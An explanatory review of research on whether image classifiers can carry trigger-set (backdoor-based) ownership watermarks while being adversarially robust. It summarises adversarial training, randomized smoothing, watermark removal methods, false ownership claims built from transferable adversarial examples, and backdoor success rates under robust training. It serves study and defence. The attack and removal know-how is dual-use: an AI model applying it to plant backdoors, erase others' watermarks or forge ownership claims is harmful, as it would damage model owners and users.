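# Can one model carry a robust watermark and also be adversarially robust?

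## What do a watermark and adversarial robustness each ask of a model?

A model watermark is a secret behaviour that the owner of a machine-learning model plants in it to prove later where a copy came from. A model is adversarially robust if its answer stays correct under any change to the input up to a stated size. A developer may well want a watermark because training a model takes a lot of data, computing and expertise, and a customer can pass the model on. The developer may also want robustness because people will tamper with the input to a model that steers a car or checks faces. The two aims look hard to combine because the usual watermark consists of inputs on which the model gives a strange answer, and an adversarially robust model must not give strange answers close to ordinary inputs.

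Both ideas are simplest to state for a classifier, a function f that takes an input x, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images of animals and vehicles in ten classes (50,000 for training, 10,000 for testing), or ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until a loss function that measures its mistakes is small on the training images. Ordinary training does little to determine how the model labels images unlike those it was trained on, or even slightly altered versions of the training images.

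### Adversarial examples and two defences

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In images the change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers define "slightly" by choosing a measure of distance and a budget, which is the largest distance allowed. The L-infinity distance between two pictures is the largest difference at any single pixel value. The usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an L2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by the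 full 255, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. The one-pixel change is modest in L2 but as large as possible in L-infinity.

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as a problem in two layers:

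min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, y for the correct label, δ for the attacker's change and ε for the budget, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack. An algorithm starts from a random point within the budget, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the picture back whenever a step leaves the budget. On CIFAR-10 the team used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. With plain training, their wide network labelled 95.2% of test pictures correctly. With adversarial training, it labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

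Those scores are out of date, but defended models are still less accurate on untouched pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a perturbation budget of 8/255 gets 93.6% of untouched pictures right, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. Under a standard set of four attacks, the robust model's accuracy falls to 75.28%.

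Scores of this kind record only that particular attacks failed, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. Randomized smoothing gives a proof instead. It replaces the classifier f by a smoothed classifier g, which takes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that f gives most often. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the top label comes up with probability at least p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B, then g's answer cannot change within an L2 radius of

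R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R comes to about 0.64. The reasoning is that a small shift of the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only a little compared with its width, so only a limited share of the votes can change sides. The proof assumes nothing about f, which may be a network of any size. In practice one has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with very high probability and not with certainty. It is also expensive in accuracy. On ImageNet the team could certify correct answers on 49% of pictures at radius 0.5, and on 12% at radius 3.0.

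### Planting a mark with wrong answers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the input sets off. Security researchers usually study backdoors as attacks, but *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) uses one as proof of ownership. The scheme relies on the fact that neural networks have far more parameters than their task needs and can memorise arbitrary labels while still performing the task. It has three stages.

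1. **Choosing the key.** The owner collects a trigger set, the secret inputs with chosen labels that will later verify the watermark. Adi and colleagues took 100 abstract images and drew a class at random for each, so that one swirl of colour became an "automobile". The owner then makes a cryptographic commitment to every image and label. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the contents, and the owner cannot swap them afterwards. The owner publishes the envelopes with a timestamp before any dispute arises.
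2. **Marking the model.** The owner trains on the ordinary pictures and the triggers together, adding two trigger images to each batch of 100. On CIFAR-10 this works out at ten showings of each trigger in every pass through the data, against one for each photograph. The owner can do this from the start or continue the training of a finished model.
3. **Verification.** The owner opens the envelopes for a judge. The judge checks that they match the published commitments, that the labels really are wrong (for an abstract image any label is), and that the suspect model returns them on all but a small tolerated share of the triggers.

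The judge only needs to query the suspect model (black-box access), not read its weights (white-box access). The judge must also keep the triggers secret, because a thief who learns them can retrain the model on them with other labels.

Adi and colleagues trained a watermarked network from scratch. It gave the chosen label on all 100 triggers and classified 93.81% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 93.42% for an unmarked network. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the marked network scored 73.67% and the unmarked one 74.01%. Unlike adversarial training, watermarking barely changed accuracy. Adi and colleagues require a watermark to preserve accuracy and be hard to remove. They also require that nobody be able to prepare a key in advance that claims other people's models, or pose as the owner after seeing only the sealed envelopes.

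### How many matches count as proof

A model with no connection to the owner will still hit some of the random labels by luck. Szyller, Atli and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, a scheme that marks the answers a prediction service sends out, gave the formula for how often luck is enough. For n triggers, m classes and a pass mark of k matches, the probability is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

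P = sum from j = k to n of C(n, j) × (1/m)^j × (1 − 1/m)^(n−j)

With 100 triggers and ten classes, an unrelated model matches ten labels on average, with a standard deviation of three. The probability of 50 or more matches is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴. Measured baselines are consistent with this, as Adi and colleagues' unmarked networks matched 7 of the 100 labels on CIFAR-10 and 1 of the 100 on CIFAR-100. A judge can therefore let half the triggers fail and still rule out coincidence, so a thief must make more than half of them fail to defeat the test. More classes make chance matches rarer. With 256 classes and only 70 triggers, Szyller and colleagues could tolerate an error rate of 80% and keep the probability of a chance pass under 2⁻⁶⁴.

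All this assumes that each trigger matches independently with probability 1/m. This holds if the owner draws the labels uniformly at random and without regard to the suspect model, however that model behaves. A model that called every abstract image a frog would still score about ten, since about ten of the labels would be "frog". But the argument depends on the random draw, and a judge who opens an envelope cannot see how the owner chose the labels inside.

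A dishonest accuser who has both models could search for inputs on which they disagree and register the suspect's own answers as the watermark. Timestamps prevent this, but they don't prevent the attack in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In that attack, the accuser trains a model, makes adversarial examples against it, and commits to those examples together with the wrong labels they produce. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that they fool other models trained on similar data in the same way, so a stranger's model may match the committed labels even if it is trained later. Such claims succeeded against all five well-known schemes tested, and also against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service. The 10⁻²⁴ figure is the probability of an accidental match, so it offers no protection against fraud.

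Here adversarial robustness would help the watermark. Mądry and colleagues found that training against a stronger attack made transferred examples less effective. If most models resisted these examples, such false claims would be harder to make.

### Two meanings of "robust"

Papers on watermarking often call a mark robust when it survives attempts to erase it, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on fresh or existing data). Adversarial robustness is a different property, because it concerns changes to the input of a fixed model, whereas a watermark with fixed triggers has to survive changes to the model. Unremovability, a term Adi and colleagues already used, is a clearer name for a watermark's survival when someone alters or copies the model to erase it. Copying includes model extraction, in which a thief trains a new model on the original's answers to queries without ever obtaining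 its weights. Neither property implies the other. Adi and colleagues tested their marks against several kinds of fine-tuning, but nothing in their training procedure would make the same networks resist adversarial examples.

The word has yet another use for marked pictures. In *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026), a robust watermark is one that a decoder can still read after noise, JPEG compression or a change of perspective has altered the image. That concerns a different object, and three terms keep the objects apart:

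- A **model watermark** is a mark that the owner plants in a model to identify the model itself.
- An **output watermark** is a detectable statistical signal in the text, images or audio that a model generates.
- A **fingerprint** is a trait that a model already has and that its owner uses to recognise copies, although some authors also give the name to planted marks.

### The distance argument

A trigger-set watermark conflicts with adversarial robustness when a trigger lies too close to an input with a different label. Suppose the model correctly classifies x as y and is stable to radius r around it, so that f(x′) = y for every x′ within distance r of x. Let t be a trigger at distance d from x, with a watermark label ℓ that differs from y. If d is at most r, stability requires f(t) = y while the watermark requires f(t) = ℓ, so both can hold only if d exceeds r. If the owner also wants the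 trigger to keep working after alterations up to size s, the ball of radius r around x and the ball of radius s around t must not overlap, so d must exceed r + s.

Whether a trigger is too close to the original picture depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a trigger changes one pixel value from black to full brightness. Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the change is far outside the protected region, so it doesn't conflict with the robustness requirement. In L2 the change has length 1.0, so a classifier with a certified radius of 1.2 around that picture cannot change its prediction when the trigger is added.

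The argument also applies to each input separately. If 100 triggers were each very close to a different training photograph, they would directly rule out stability at 100 of 50,000 photographs, or 0.2%. That loss would be hard to notice in a model that already fails on a quarter of its test pictures. The conflict extends to every picture when the owner can turn any picture into a trigger with a faint alteration, because each picture then has a mislabelled neighbour. Some designs deliberately come close to this. One scheme in Liu and colleagues' survey uses a trained encoder to make triggers indistinguishable from the original pictures, to guard against forgery.

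There are three ways out.

Adversarial robustness, as Mądry and colleagues define it, is an average over inputs from the data distribution and their near neighbours, so it places no condition on a picture that is far from all of them. Adi and colleagues' triggers are abstract images, which differ from any photograph of a truck by much more than 8/255 at many pixels, so they easily satisfy d > r. But distance alone does not prevent a conflict. In *Conflicting Interactions among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan measured a loss of adversarial robustness even with triggers from an unrelated set of images.

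If a trigger's assigned label ℓ is the correct label y, the contradiction between the watermark and robustness disappears at every distance. Adversarial frontier stitching, a 2017 method that both Adi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues describe, works this way. The owner generates adversarial examples and fine-tunes the model to label them correctly, so the watermark is the model's correct answers on inputs that other models mislabel. The binomial calculation no longer applies, because an unrelated model's chance of giving the correct label is not 1/m. That chance should rise as more developers adopt adversarial training.

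Mądry and colleagues described the defender's task as training a model with no adversarial examples, "or at least so that an adversary cannot find them easily". A watermarked model could meet the second goal without meeting the first. A mislabelled trigger might lie well within 8/255 of a photograph and escape every practical attack, so the model would pass the test for adversarial robustness and still carry its mark. A certificate rules out such a trigger within its radius. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) points out that certification also protects a model against backdoors that act as small perturbations, but not against other kinds, such as those that a particular object in the scene sets off. With randomized smoothing, the trigger may remain in the underlying network f, but the smoothed model takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input,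 so a judge who queries it gets the ordinary label.

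## What happens to each when one classifier is given both?

The distance argument allows a classifier to be stable around every photograph and still return secret labels on inputs far from all of them, but it doesn't establish whether training will find such a classifier. Szyller and Asokan tested this in a study published in 2023. They planted a trigger-set watermark and applied adversarial training in the same run, then compared the result with models that had only one of the two.

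The experiments used three image datasets, CIFAR-10, MNIST (small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (the same format, with pieces of clothing). Each watermark consisted of 100 triggers from a different dataset. The digit classifier had to memorise random labels for pictures of clothing, the clothing classifier for digits, and the CIFAR-10 classifier for traffic signs. The networks were small, with four layers for the greyscale pictures and 20 for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training used the multi-step attack of Mądry and colleagues, with a budget of 10/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on the other two. Because results vary from run to run, each single mechanism was tested on five models and each pair on ten. A pair counted as conflicting if combining the mechanisms lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, with or without an attack, or lowered watermark accuracy (the share of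 triggers that get the chosen label) by more than 30 points.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack, adversarial training only | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy under attack, with the watermark as well | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on untouched pictures, adversarial training only | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy on untouched pictures, with the watermark as well | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
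| Watermark accuracy, watermark only | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Watermark accuracy, with adversarial training as well | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Szyller and Asokan had suspected that adversarial training would make the triggers harder to learn. It didn't, but adding the watermark reduced adversarial robustness. Some of that loss reflects lower overall accuracy, since a model that gets an unaltered picture wrong is unlikely to get it right under attack. But the attack also overturned a larger share of the marked model's correct answers. On CIFAR-10, it overturned about 17%, compared with about 7% for the unmarked model. On Fashion-MNIST, it overturned about 36%, compared with about 21%.

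The watermark also lowered accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures from 0.92 to 0.82 before any adversarial training, whereas Adi and colleagues' watermark had not reduced accuracy. The 20-layer network may have been too small to learn 100 arbitrary exceptions without losing accuracy. Szyller and Asokan think a larger model is unlikely to help, because all their models reached a low training loss. This evidence is indirect, since they tried only one network per dataset. A network with a low training loss can fit the data, but it may still lack the capacity to also keep its predictions stable under small changes to every picture.

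### Attempts to ease the conflict

In the main experiment, adversarial training covered the triggers too, so the model learned a random label for a whole neighbourhood of each traffic sign. Training on the triggers in the ordinary way and using adversarial training only for the photographs barely helped. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 0.65 to 0.69, but watermark accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.90. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack stayed at 0.51.

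The same remedy worked well in another of their experiments. Differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can influence a model, had cut the watermark accuracy on MNIST to 0.36, and exempting the triggers brought it back to 0.97. There, the training procedure had blocked the watermark, so changing the procedure could restore it. With adversarial training, learning the triggers seems to make the model easier to attack, however it learns them.

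In an extended version of the paper, Szyller and Asokan also tried weaker settings. Lowering the budget from 0.25 to 0.1 ended the conflict on Fashion-MNIST but left the model without useful protection against larger changes. On CIFAR-10, the conflict remained at every budget they tried. Cutting the triggers from 100 to 25 raised accuracy under attack, but not enough to end the conflict on either dataset. It also raised the probability of a chance match on CIFAR-10 from 10⁻⁹² to 10⁻¹⁸. That is still easily low enough to prove ownership, so the number of triggers needed for proof doesn't cause the conflict.

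Two other ways of proving ownership behaved differently. With radioactive data, the owner makes imperceptible changes to some of the training pictures (10% in this test), and a model trained on the set has a lower loss on the changed pictures than on the originals. Adversarial training reduced this difference on CIFAR-10 from 0.202 to 0.003, below the pass mark of 0.01, while accuracy under attack stayed at 0.81. The changes resemble small adversarial perturbations, and adversarial training replaces every picture with a freshly perturbed one, so it overwrites them. Dataset inference doesn't plant anything, but tests whether a suspect model treats the owner's training pictures differently from unseen ones. It worked as well with adversarial training as without it, although it also wrongly flagged innocent models.

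The faint mark disappeared without reducing adversarial robustness, as expected for a signal within the attacker's budget. The distant triggers survived but reduced robustness, which does not follow from the distance argument.

### Was the attack strong enough?

The 0.82 is suspiciously high for a 20-layer network attacked with a budget larger than 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' much wider network scored 45.8% at 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best CIFAR-10 models of the time barely exceeded 70% under L-infinity attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, uses ten models from the public RobustBench leaderboard whose scores at 8/255 range from 43.21% to 70.69%.

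A weak attack is the most likely explanation for the 0.82 score. Szyller and Asokan do not report how many steps their attack took or any result under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks used for the leaderboard scores. They also do not state the distance measure. Budgets of 0.25 and 10/255 are typical of L-infinity, but if 10/255 (about 0.04) were an L2 budget, it would be tiny, and a score of 0.82 would be unremarkable.

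The comparison is still informative because the same attack found many more failures in the marked models than in the unmarked ones. But it doesn't show how many failures a thorough search would find in either. A stronger attack would lower both scores, and the 17-point gap could shrink or grow. The watermark may also have changed how easily a gradient-based attack makes progress, which is not quite the same as changing how many adversarial examples exist.

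### Four published watermarks under sparse attacks

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, measured the damage with other attacks and on larger images. They trained 18-layer networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and embedded four published watermarks. This comparison used no adversarial training, so it isolates a watermark's effect on an ordinary classifier.

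Their attacks limit how many pixels change (the L0 distance) but not how much each one changes. One attack looks for a single alteration of up to 200 pixels, less than 0.5% of the total, that fools the model on as many pictures as possible. The other, a sparse version of AutoAttack, computes a separate alteration for each picture of up to 50 pixels, less than 0.1% of the total.

| Model | Accuracy on untouched pictures | Success of one alteration for all pictures | Success of tailored alterations |
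|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 98.3% | 2.4% | 32.4% |
| Entangled watermark | 95.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Smoothed-weight watermark | 97.2% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Margin-based watermark | 89.8% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| MEA-Defender | 87.9% | 67.1% | 80.1% |

The entangled and smoothed-weight schemes both stamp a secret pattern on pictures of one class and train the model to classify them as another. To protect the mark from removal, the entangled scheme makes the network process stamped and ordinary pictures alike, while the smoothed-weight scheme trains the mark under random noise in the weights. The distance argument predicts trouble for both schemes, because a stamp that covers few pixels turns many pictures into triggers that are close to the originals.

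An attacker doesn't need to know the stamp. The network has learned a shortcut, an easy cue that it relies on instead of the object's harder features, and a search for any small alteration with a large effect tends to find one that triggers it. When Zhu and colleagues aimed the attack from the watermark's source class to its target class, it succeeded on 80.8% and 75.2% of attempts against the two marked models, compared with 8.4% against unmarked ones. When they gave the attack no target, the inputs that the entangled models misclassified tended to end up in the watermark's target classes.

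MEA-Defender, whose triggers combine pictures from two classes instead of using a stamp, was nearly as vulnerable. The margin-based scheme did the least damage. It uses pictures with random wrong labels, which makes it the closest of the four to Szyller and Asokan's watermark. Zhu and colleagues consider that this comparison makes the scheme look better than it should, because it includes adversarial training on its own triggers, which makes the model slightly more robust in general. They therefore gave full adversarial training to models with and without the margin-based watermark, and attacked them at successive stages of training with a five-step L-infinity attack. The watermarked models were consistently less robust. A five-step attack is also weak, but the result is in the same direction as Szyller and Asokan's.

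Zhu and colleagues computed a single pattern that, when subtracted from the margin-based triggers, would make the model label them correctly again. Adding this pattern to new pictures caused far more errors than adding Gaussian noise. This suggests that the network had learned the wrong labels partly as a general rule that also applied to other pictures, even though those labels were random. An outsider could not compute the pattern, because doing so requires the secret triggers and their labels.

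### Why distant triggers do harm

The distance argument concerns which functions can exist, and it measures distance in pixels. But a network's last layer separates the classes by features that earlier layers have extracted. Szyller and Asokan cite earlier evidence that triggers and ordinary training pictures are indistinguishable in the last layer. They conjecture that the triggers are close to the training data in these features, and that the triggers' random labels make it easier for an attack to find a change that causes a wrong answer.

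This may happen because two similar traffic signs can have different labels, such as "frog" and "truck", and the network has to amplify small differences between them to tell them apart. It uses the same weights for photographs, so it amplifies similar details there too, and a slight change to a photograph then moves the internal features further than before. Adversarial training counteracts this sensitivity, and the final weights are a compromise. None of these experiments measured the amplification directly, so this explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the failure of the separate-training remedy.

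Zhu and colleagues add a second mechanism, which concerns how watermarks resist removal. They built a deliberately crude watermark on CIFAR-100 by relabelling unaltered pictures of one class as another and training on them after every ordinary batch. The boundary between the two classes moved until the model misclassified nearly the whole source class. When a thief trained a copy on the model's answers, the copy made the same mistake, so the watermark survived almost perfectly. Overall accuracy fell by only about 1%, because the source class was one of a hundred. Zhu and colleagues conclude that existing watermarks resist removal largely because they damage the decision boundary, and that this damage also exposes the model to attack.

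Their own figures only partly support the idea that a watermark becomes harder to remove by making the model more vulnerable. If that were the whole explanation, the most vulnerable models would have the most durable watermarks. On Imagenette, the universal attack succeeded on 71.0% of images against the model with the smoothed-weight watermark, but extracted copies of that model gave the owner's label on only 5.8% of the triggers. With the margin-based watermark, the attack succeeded on only 12.3% of images, and extracted copies gave the owner's label on 33.2% of the triggers. Shifting the decision boundary can make a watermark durable, as the crude example proves, but the durability of these watermarks was not proportional to the harm they did.

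### When adversarial training strengthens a backdoor

If triggers harm the model because their labels are arbitrary, a watermark that follows a simple rule might work better in an adversarially trained model. Research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a trigger much as an owner would plant a watermark, offers some evidence for this.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, placed a small sticker in the corner of 5% of the training pictures, all from the target class, and left their correct labels unchanged. The aim was for the model to associate the sticker with that class and assign any stickered picture to it. Compared with plain training, adversarial training raised the success rate from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST, from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. With a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10,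 the rate rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. Training for certified robustness had a similar effect.

Their explanation is that adversarial training changes which cues a network can use. An ordinary network picks up many faint regularities that predict the label, so it has little need of the sticker when the picture already shows the class. During adversarial training, the attacker can reverse any regularity that fits within the budget, which makes the faint ones useless. A sticker that changes pixels by far more than 8/255 stays recognizable under every attack and always comes with the same label, so the network relies on it. Weng and colleagues support this with maps of the pixels that most influence the answer, which follow the visible shapes in the picture more closely for the adversarially trained network. Their other triggers fit this explanation less neatly. Removing the blue channel from a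 small area is subtle to a human eye, yet adversarial training made this trigger more effective too, raising it from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10.

The trade-off claimed in the paper's title is too general. The paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) preferred the narrower claim that robust models rely on different features and so more readily learn triggers that are consistent with the class. When the attacker also changes the labels, a sticker already succeeds 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 under plain training, so adversarial training cannot raise its success rate.

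Weng and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model responded to the sticker as intended 99.9% of the time and classified 48.9% of the test pictures correctly under attack at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' unmarked network did slightly worse, against a longer attack. The networks and attacks differ, and Weng and colleagues' main comparison has no adversarially trained model without a backdoor, so the backdoor could have modestly reduced robustness without these results showing it. There is no sign that robustness collapsed, however. Weng and colleagues also report that adversarial robustness varied little between kinds of trigger.

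### The type and size of the perturbation

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment over a wider range of settings and found that adversarial training can also erase a backdoor. They put a 3×3 checkerboard on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, again with correct labels. The backdoor became stronger as the L-infinity budget rose to 12/255, where it succeeded 100% of the time. At 16/255 it almost vanished, but the model classified only about 70% of untouched pictures correctly.

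Another form of adversarial training, spatial adversarial training, removed it with far less loss of accuracy. Here the attacker shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values, which badly distorts a small checkerboard. A mild version cut the success rate to about 3% and kept accuracy at about 84%.

Triggers spread over the whole picture showed the opposite pattern. One was an image of Hello Kitty blended into each training picture at 10% strength. L-infinity training with a budget of only 4/255 cut its success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%, while spatial training failed to remove it. Random noise was much less effective than L-infinity training, leaving the trigger working 56.9% of the time at about the same accuracy on untouched pictures.

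The distance argument would not have predicted the Hello Kitty result either. A 10% blend can change a pixel value by up to 25 out of 255, well beyond a budget of 4. Adversarial training evidently works against triggers somewhat larger than the perturbations it uses, at least when those triggers are made of many small changes. In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues found the same for a faint wave pattern, which L-infinity training removed at a budget of 12/255.

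An owner who plans to train against L-infinity attacks would thus do better with a small, solid patch than with a faint overlay. However, the patch is the kind of shortcut that Zhu and colleagues' sparse attacks exploited, and L-infinity training doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who changes a few pixels completely. Such a model could do well on the usual CIFAR-10 test and still misclassify any picture on which someone places the right sticker. *Auto-ART* tests models under several distance measures because a single one can hide the worst failures. Training against both kinds of change puts the patch at risk too. Gao and colleagues combined L-infinity and spatial training and reduced the average success rate of seven backdoors on CIFAR-10 to 2.4%, though accuracy on untouched pictures fell from 94.4% to 81.6%.

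These experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and used networks of at most 50 layers. A watermark could weaken the best defended models of 2026 by a quite different amount, particularly if Szyller and Asokan's small network lacked capacity.

### Does adversarial training protect the mark from removal?

A mark that survives adversarial training may still be easy to erase. Gan, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, using CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer network. They wrote the word "TEST" on 1% of the training pictures and labelled all of these "airplane". The attacker could use a fifth of the original training data to remove the mark. The table gives the percentage of marked pictures that the model still classified as airplanes after each of six removal methods. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that weighs accuracy on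 untouched pictures against stability. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which they repeated the plain version with five different target classes.

| Removal method | Plain training | Adversarial training | TRADES | Plain training, range over five target classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.5–99.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 56.8 | 20.6 | 46.2 | 17.1–60.8 |
| Pruning inactive neurons, then fine-tuning | 74.6 | 30.8 | 37.4 | 10.4–78.0 |
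| Pruning neurons sensitive to weight changes | 25.3 | 46.5 | 23.8 | 8.6–45.9 |
| Retraining with a fine-tuned copy as teacher | 48.1 | 14.3 | 5.5 | 3.2–48.1 |
| Moving along a path between two models | 16.6 | 14.7 | 15.5 | 6.6–16.6 |
| Reconstructing the trigger and resetting neurons | 21.0 | 45.6 | 54.7 | 2.5–21.0 |

Compared with plain training, standard adversarial training made the watermark clearly weaker against three removal methods, very slightly weaker against a fourth, and stronger against the other two. Gan and colleagues see no reason to expect adversarial training to help, since removal changes the model's weights rather than its input. They don't explain why it would weaken the watermark.

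The last column suggests that the individual differences may not mean much. When only the target class changed, the survival rate after fine-tuning ranged from 17% to 61%, and most of the results for adversarial training lie within the corresponding range. Only the figures for trigger reconstruction are clearly outside it. They conflict with Weng and colleagues' finding that a defence of this type was more effective on adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-10, the defence left a complex whole-picture trigger working 39.3% of the time after plain training and 1.2% after adversarial training. Their plainly trained models had learned the trigger from wrong labels and the adversarially trained ones from correct labels, so the labels may account for some of the difference.

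## Can a watermark be designed so that robust training leaves it alone?

Szyller and Asokan's triggers survived adversarial training but made the model easier to attack, apparently because the network had to learn arbitrary wrong answers. A designer can try to avoid this weakness by using triggers whose secret label is the correct one but which other models get wrong, so that correct answers identify the marked model. Another option is to leave the network unmarked and watermark the answers it returns.

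### Adversarial examples as the mark

Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking*, wanted a mark that an owner could check through a prediction service. Ordinary pictures with correct labels were no use, since every accurate model gets them right, and the team expected arbitrary wrong labels to damage the model. They chose pictures close to the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one class to another and where different models are likely to disagree. A one-step attack produces such pictures:

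x* = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

To mark a model, its owner alters pictures by moving every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The owner collects 50 altered pictures that fool the model and 50 that don't, then fine-tunes the model until it labels all 100 correctly. Including the 50 it already labeled correctly keeps the decision boundary from moving further than necessary. On MNIST, marking reduced the accuracy of a fully connected network by 0.8% on average and hardly changed that of a recurrent network.

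To test a suspect model, the owner counts its errors on the 100 pictures. Le Merrer and colleagues assume that an unmarked model gets each one right with probability 1/2, because the pictures lie so close to a boundary between two classes. Such a model would make fewer than 42 errors about 4% of the time, and they accept a count that low as proof of the watermark. That chance of a false match is far higher than the 10⁻²⁴ available with random labels. The assumption is also doubtful, because the owner's model labelled half of these pictures correctly before it was marked. Another model that gets those 50 right needs only 9 of the other 50 to pass. When the team tested unmarked networks, some passed at ε = 0.025 and 0.1. None passed at 0.5, where each pixel value moves by half the full brightness range.

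Those unmarked networks had only ordinary training. Namba and Sakuma (2019), in *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*, object that frontier stitching is the same procedure as adversarial training, so its test can wrongly flag models that nobody marked. Figures from Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2023), in *Elevating Defenses*, suggest that Namba and Sakuma are right. An unmarked MNIST network, adversarially trained with a budget of 0.25, labelled 92.8% of pictures correctly under a 25-step attack of that size. Frontier stitching also uses 0.25 as its default ε, but its attack is weaker and aimed at a different network. The unmarked network would therefore probably make about ten errors at most on the watermark test, few enough for the owner of a marked model to wrongly claim it.

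The mark held up fairly well when Le Merrer and colleagues fine-tuned marked models on 1,000 new adversarial examples. The models lost between 18 and 37 of their 100 correct answers on average, depending on the network. Two of the three networks still passed the test every time, and the third, a recurrent network, passed 88% of the time. This was a short, one-step version of adversarial training, so it is weak evidence of how the mark would fare in a full run.

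### Triggers beyond the training budget

Thakkar and colleagues tried to answer the objection by making the triggers with a larger budget than adversarial training uses. On MNIST they trained with a budget of 0.25 and made the triggers with 0.4. On Fashion-MNIST the budgets were 0.15 and 0.3. The owner first trains an adversarially robust model without a watermark, attacks it with the larger budget to obtain 100 triggers, and then trains a new model, using adversarial training on the ordinary pictures and plain training on the triggers. The paper doesn't state the triggers' labels, but its reasoning only works if they are the correct ones.

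The larger budget is needed to distinguish the marked model from other robust models. It isn't needed to keep the model robust, because correct labels remove the contradiction in the distance argument at any distance. Stability out to 0.25 doesn't guarantee stability at 0.4, and the unmarked MNIST network's accuracy fell from 92.8% at 0.25 to 46.3% at 0.3 and 0.1% at 0.4. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell from 71.0% at 0.15 to 0.4% at 0.3.

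| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack, no watermark | 92.8% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy under attack, triggers from an unrelated dataset | 88.4% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy under attack, larger-budget triggers | 92.0% | 65.8% |
| Watermark accuracy, triggers from an unrelated dataset | 100% | 100% |
| Watermark accuracy, larger-budget triggers | 100% | 93% |

The new triggers cut the loss in accuracy under attack from 4.4 points to 0.8 on MNIST, and from 13.2 to 5.1 on Fashion-MNIST. The distance argument doesn't explain the remaining five points on Fashion-MNIST. One possibility is that the attack had given these pictures the internal features of another class, so the network still had to bend its decision boundary to label them correctly. Thakkar and colleagues suspect some interference between the two budgets. Adversarial examples are not especially hard to memorise. *Persistence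 of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Adi and colleagues' method embedded them with 100% watermark accuracy in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with about the same test accuracy as other triggers.

The robustness scores come from short attacks. During training, each attack step changed a pixel value by 0.01, so 25 steps would only just reach the limit of a 0.25 budget. If the test used the same step size, a longer attack would probably lower all the scores and might change the gaps between them.

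A more serious problem is that nobody measured how many of the triggers an independent model gets right. The 0.1% is the unmarked network's score on examples made against that same network. Such examples fool other networks less reliably, so an independent robust model could score much higher on the owner's triggers, and the pass mark is only 50%.

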